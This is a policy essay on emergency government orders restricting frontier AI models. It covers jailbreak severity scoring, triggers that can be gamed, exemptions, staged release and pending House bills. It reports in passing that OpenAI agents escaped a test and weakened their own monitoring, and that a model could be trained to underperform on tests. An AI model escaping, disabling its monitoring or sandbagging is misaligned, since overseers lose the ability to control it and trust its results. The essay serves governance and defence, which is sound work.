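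On day 14 two engineers and a retired judge with a security clearance review the file. They find that the first order was justified. The company now has a filter that recognises split requests, so they end the wider restriction and keep the narrow one. A rival then releases a model that can write the same attacks. By day 30 the controller makers have repaired most of the affected systems. The Secretary wants to renew the order until they finish, but restricting Heron alone would no longer keep the attacks from anyone. She lets the order lapse and puts her effort into the remaining repairs.

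### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

On day 3 the Secretary needs a way to compare one finding with another. The severity scale that Anthropic proposed on 30 June scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

1. **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available, including weaker AI models.
2. **Breadth** is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
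3. **Ease of weaponization** is high if the jailbreak works on the first or second try, and low if it takes skilled prompting and many retries.
4. **Discoverability** is high if the technique is already online, and low if finding it takes specialist knowledge.

In the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity. It was also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

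The June proposal explains what earns a high or low score on each criterion but not how to combine the four, and this matters a great deal. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 3. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon bypass, it might score 0 for gain, 1 for breadth, 2 for ease and, now that the press has described it, 3 for discoverability. The Heron finding, treated the same way, might score 3, 1, 1 and 1. Both add up to 6, although only Heron gives attackers anything new. If officials instead multiply the gain by the sum of the other three scores, the Amazon bypass gets

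0 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 0

and Heron gets

3 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 9

which is much closer to the difference in danger.

A developer that scores its own product also has a reason to score it low. In the Heron case, CAISI and the outside evaluator each assign a score, and if they disagree about the gain, the Secretary knows which test to run next. The scale is also meant for misuse by people, so it would be little help with an agent that switches off its own monitoring without being jailbroken.

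### Whether fixed triggers can be gamed

Winter and Bullock recommend conditional rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. If officials publish the trigger in advance, they don't have to decide in a hurry what counts as dangerous, and it is harder for them to single out a company they dislike.

However, developers can game such a trigger. De Mooy points out that a company can train a model just under a computing-power limit, or use cheap additional training to make it more capable without crossing the limit. Limits also go out of date. Winter and Bullock cite a vetoed 2024 California bill that covered only models costing over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run reportedly cost less than $6 million.

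A trigger based on what a model can do is harder to avoid, but a developer could still train the model to do badly on the test. Officials should therefore keep the exact tasks secret and change them. A model can also miss the trigger by chance. If the trigger is 5 successes in 20 attempts, a model that succeeds 30 percent of the time will miss it in about 24 percent of tests. If the trigger is 50 successes in 200 attempts, the same model will miss it in only about 5 percent. Testers should run many more attempts than the 20 that CAISI managed in the Heron case, if they can do so within hours.

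Rivals could also try to set off the trigger with an exaggerated report, so a second team has to repeat the finding before anyone signs an order. Officials should still be able to act when a danger falls outside the trigger, because no list will include every danger. For those orders, it is reasonable to require a written explanation and a shorter term, perhaps seven days.

### Whether exemptions show attackers where to apply

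A foreign intelligence service may set up a testing company if it knows that safety testers keep their access. This risk applies to only one of the four exemptions. The repair and security exemptions cover people who already work for the developer, and the vulnerability reporting exemption lets people send information without giving them access to the model. To protect the testing exemption, officials can limit it to organisations that had a contract before the emergency and accept no new applicants until day 3. This would not stop an intelligence service whose company got its contract well before the emergency.

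Stolen passwords are probably the greater danger. Suppose that on any given day an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking over any one exempt account. With 400 accounts over 18 days, the chance that at least one falls is

1 − 0.9999^7,200 ≈ 0.51

or about 51 percent. With 100 accounts it is about 16 percent. So the order should limit the number of accounts as well as the number of organisations, and the developer should record everything the exempt users do. Having no exemptions would reduce this risk to zero, but it would also stop the repair, as the harm to safety work in June suggests.

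### Disabling one ability

Blocking one ability keeps most users online, but it works only if the developer can separate that ability from the rest. Anthropic's new classifier, for example, also interrupted ordinary coding. A block that nobody has tried to break also gives officials a false sense of security, so the testers spent the first three days trying to beat Heron's filter.

Officials should readmit users based on tests like these, as the FAA did with altimeters, not on promises of investment or cooperation.

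### Publication, expiry and review

The order should have a public part and a secret annex. The public part sets out what the developer must block, who is exempt and what would end the restriction. The annex holds the jailbreak itself and any intelligence sources. Officials might move anything embarrassing into the annex, but the reviewer on day 14 can check for that. For deciding what belongs there, De Mooy sensibly suggests that secrecy should protect technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review.

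An emergency order should put the end date on the restriction, not on the exemption as in the Huawei case, so that officials have to make the case for continuing the restriction. The main argument against automatic expiry is that a danger can outlast the deadline, and a developer may stall until the order runs out. But the Secretary can issue a new order if new tests show that the danger remains, so a developer would gain little by stalling.

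Independent review is hard to staff because few people understand frontier models, hold a security clearance and also have no financial tie to a developer. That pool may be growing. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that California passed a law in September to certify independent AI evaluators. That month, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access from inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this. An evaluator already working inside the company could also repeat a finding within hours.

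The US Constitution gives another reason for review, because courts are suspicious of any rule that makes people get permission before they speak. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that controls on releasing a model could count as such a rule, but that courts will probably allow them if the procedure protects the developer. They also think an agency would need new legislation from Congress to run an approval system.

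### What has to exist beforehand

A procedure like this fails if the Secretary's staff spend the first six hours looking for a phone number. Winter and Bullock argue that government agencies cannot quickly set up secure ways to share information with each other, and that hiring experts and arranging secure tests takes years. The government could rehearse the Heron case every few months, with a different danger each time, and record how long the second test took and whether the exempt staff kept their access.

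Officials also have to hear about the danger. Winter and Bullock want federal protection for employees who report a serious risk even when their company has broken no law. California protects only some staff, mainly those who manage catastrophic risks. The federal protection would matter most for dangers inside a company. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing because they wanted to keep releases on schedule.

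### Staged release by developers

Developers already keep something like a permanent exemption list. The trusted partners who can use Mythos 5, the less guarded of Anthropic's two models, belong to Project Glasswing and include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI has a staged-release programme called Daybreak and also ran the limited preview of GPT-5.6.

People left out of the GPT-5.6 preview got the same model two weeks later, while those left out of Glasswing can use Fable 5 but may never get Mythos 5. The Glasswing arrangement is easier to justify on safety grounds, because an unguarded model is still dangerous after two weeks, but it makes the choice of partners much more important.

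Large companies are the easiest to choose because they have security teams and lawyers. De Mooy warns that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate for access. Yet a few volunteers may maintain a program that thousands of companies depend on, and a flaw in it is as useful to an attacker as a flaw in a bank's software. Now that officials approve the lists, political favouritism is also possible. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee. Published criteria would help with both problems. For example, an organisation could qualify by running critical infrastructure or maintaining widely used software, and some places could be reserved for small teams.

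President Trump's executive order of June 2026 encourages early access but does not guarantee defenders a minimum head start. The debate before the signing was about the government's access, which some industry officials wanted to limit to 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A developer could give the government its full 30 days, give the partners the model one day before the public, and still comply with the order. A minimum head start for the partners, based on how long they need to test and install repairs, would improve security more than a longer period for the government.

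### The bills in Congress

Where export law applies, the Commerce Secretary could already put most of this procedure into an is-informed letter. Only Congress can make this mandatory or apply the procedure to a developer's own use of a model. House members have proposed three relevant measures.

The first was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a discussion draft on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would block state laws on AI development for three years. According to EY, a consulting firm, its main requirements for frontier developers are outside audits, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection. These requirements would help officials learn of a danger early.

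On 23 July Obernolte introduced a shorter bill drawn from that draft, the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which includes an emergency power. Members unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act the same day in response to the OpenAI agents' escape, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). The table compares the emergency powers in both bills with Lutnick's letter, using the text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) for the second bill.

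| | Letter of 12 June | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary |
| Trigger | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already happened outside testing |
| Developer's own use | Foreign employees only | Covered | Covered, if the company also offers the model to others |
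| End date | None | 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time | None |
| Review | None promised | A hearing within the department; a court only after a final order | A decision by the department within five days of a petition; an appeals court |
| Required exemptions | None | None | None |

Of the two, the FRONTIER Act is closer to the procedure above. It would let the Secretary restrict one use, one group or one way of accessing a model. Every order would have to describe the danger, give the developer a timetable and state what would end the restriction. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days, with a classified annex if necessary.

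But the bill would have done little to open an 18-day order like the one in June to scrutiny. Courts could review the first order during its 45 days only on constitutional grounds. The developer could ask for a hearing, but the Secretary could choose the hearing officer and take 30 days to decide. The bill would require the Secretary to publish a decision to rescind the first order, but not the order itself.

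The bill would also make this power the only way for the government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent another export letter, because a future secretary could cite foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did, and argue that the rule does not apply.

Its definition of a frontier model is another weakness. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and officials could raise that number but never lower it. As training methods improve, a model trained with fewer calculations could become just as dangerous, and officials couldn't extend the bill to cover it. The AI Kill Switch Act initially sets its threshold at a training cost of $100 million, the same figure that went out of date in California, but it would make officials update the definition every year.

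The AI Kill Switch Act would not have applied to the Amazon bypass, because researchers found it in a test and nobody had reported an attack. The bill is a much better fit for the October case, in which OpenAI agents weakened their monitoring. The July escape is harder to classify, because it began inside a test and the bill excludes "structured testing". The bill defines one kind of structured testing as taking place in a controlled environment, so the exclusion arguably stopped applying once the agents got out. Adding a sentence to the bill that ends the exclusion when agents escape a test would settle the question.

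The bill's most useful provision may be its requirement that large developers keep the technical ability to cut off one account, one pattern of use or the whole model. Officials can order a narrow restriction only if the developer can carry it out. They would also have to consider requiring gentler steps, such as disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version.

Neither bill had reached the House floor by 17 September, when *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill had. Later that month, according to Lau and colleagues, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills, and the White House signed a voluntary accord with the leading developers instead. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the findings. Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when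 its current term ends, will lapse.

Amodei's June 2026 proposal, unlike both bills, would base the power to block a model on "third-party assessment", as quoted by Rozenshtein. Under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could issue a first order without any technical assessment, and the AI Kill Switch Act requires only consultation with other officials. An outside assessment would make it harder to use the power against a company for political reasons, but it could take weeks, and an attacker may need only a day. A law can allow for both speed and outside assessment by letting the Secretary act alone for the first three days and requiring the outside evaluator's agreement to continue the order.
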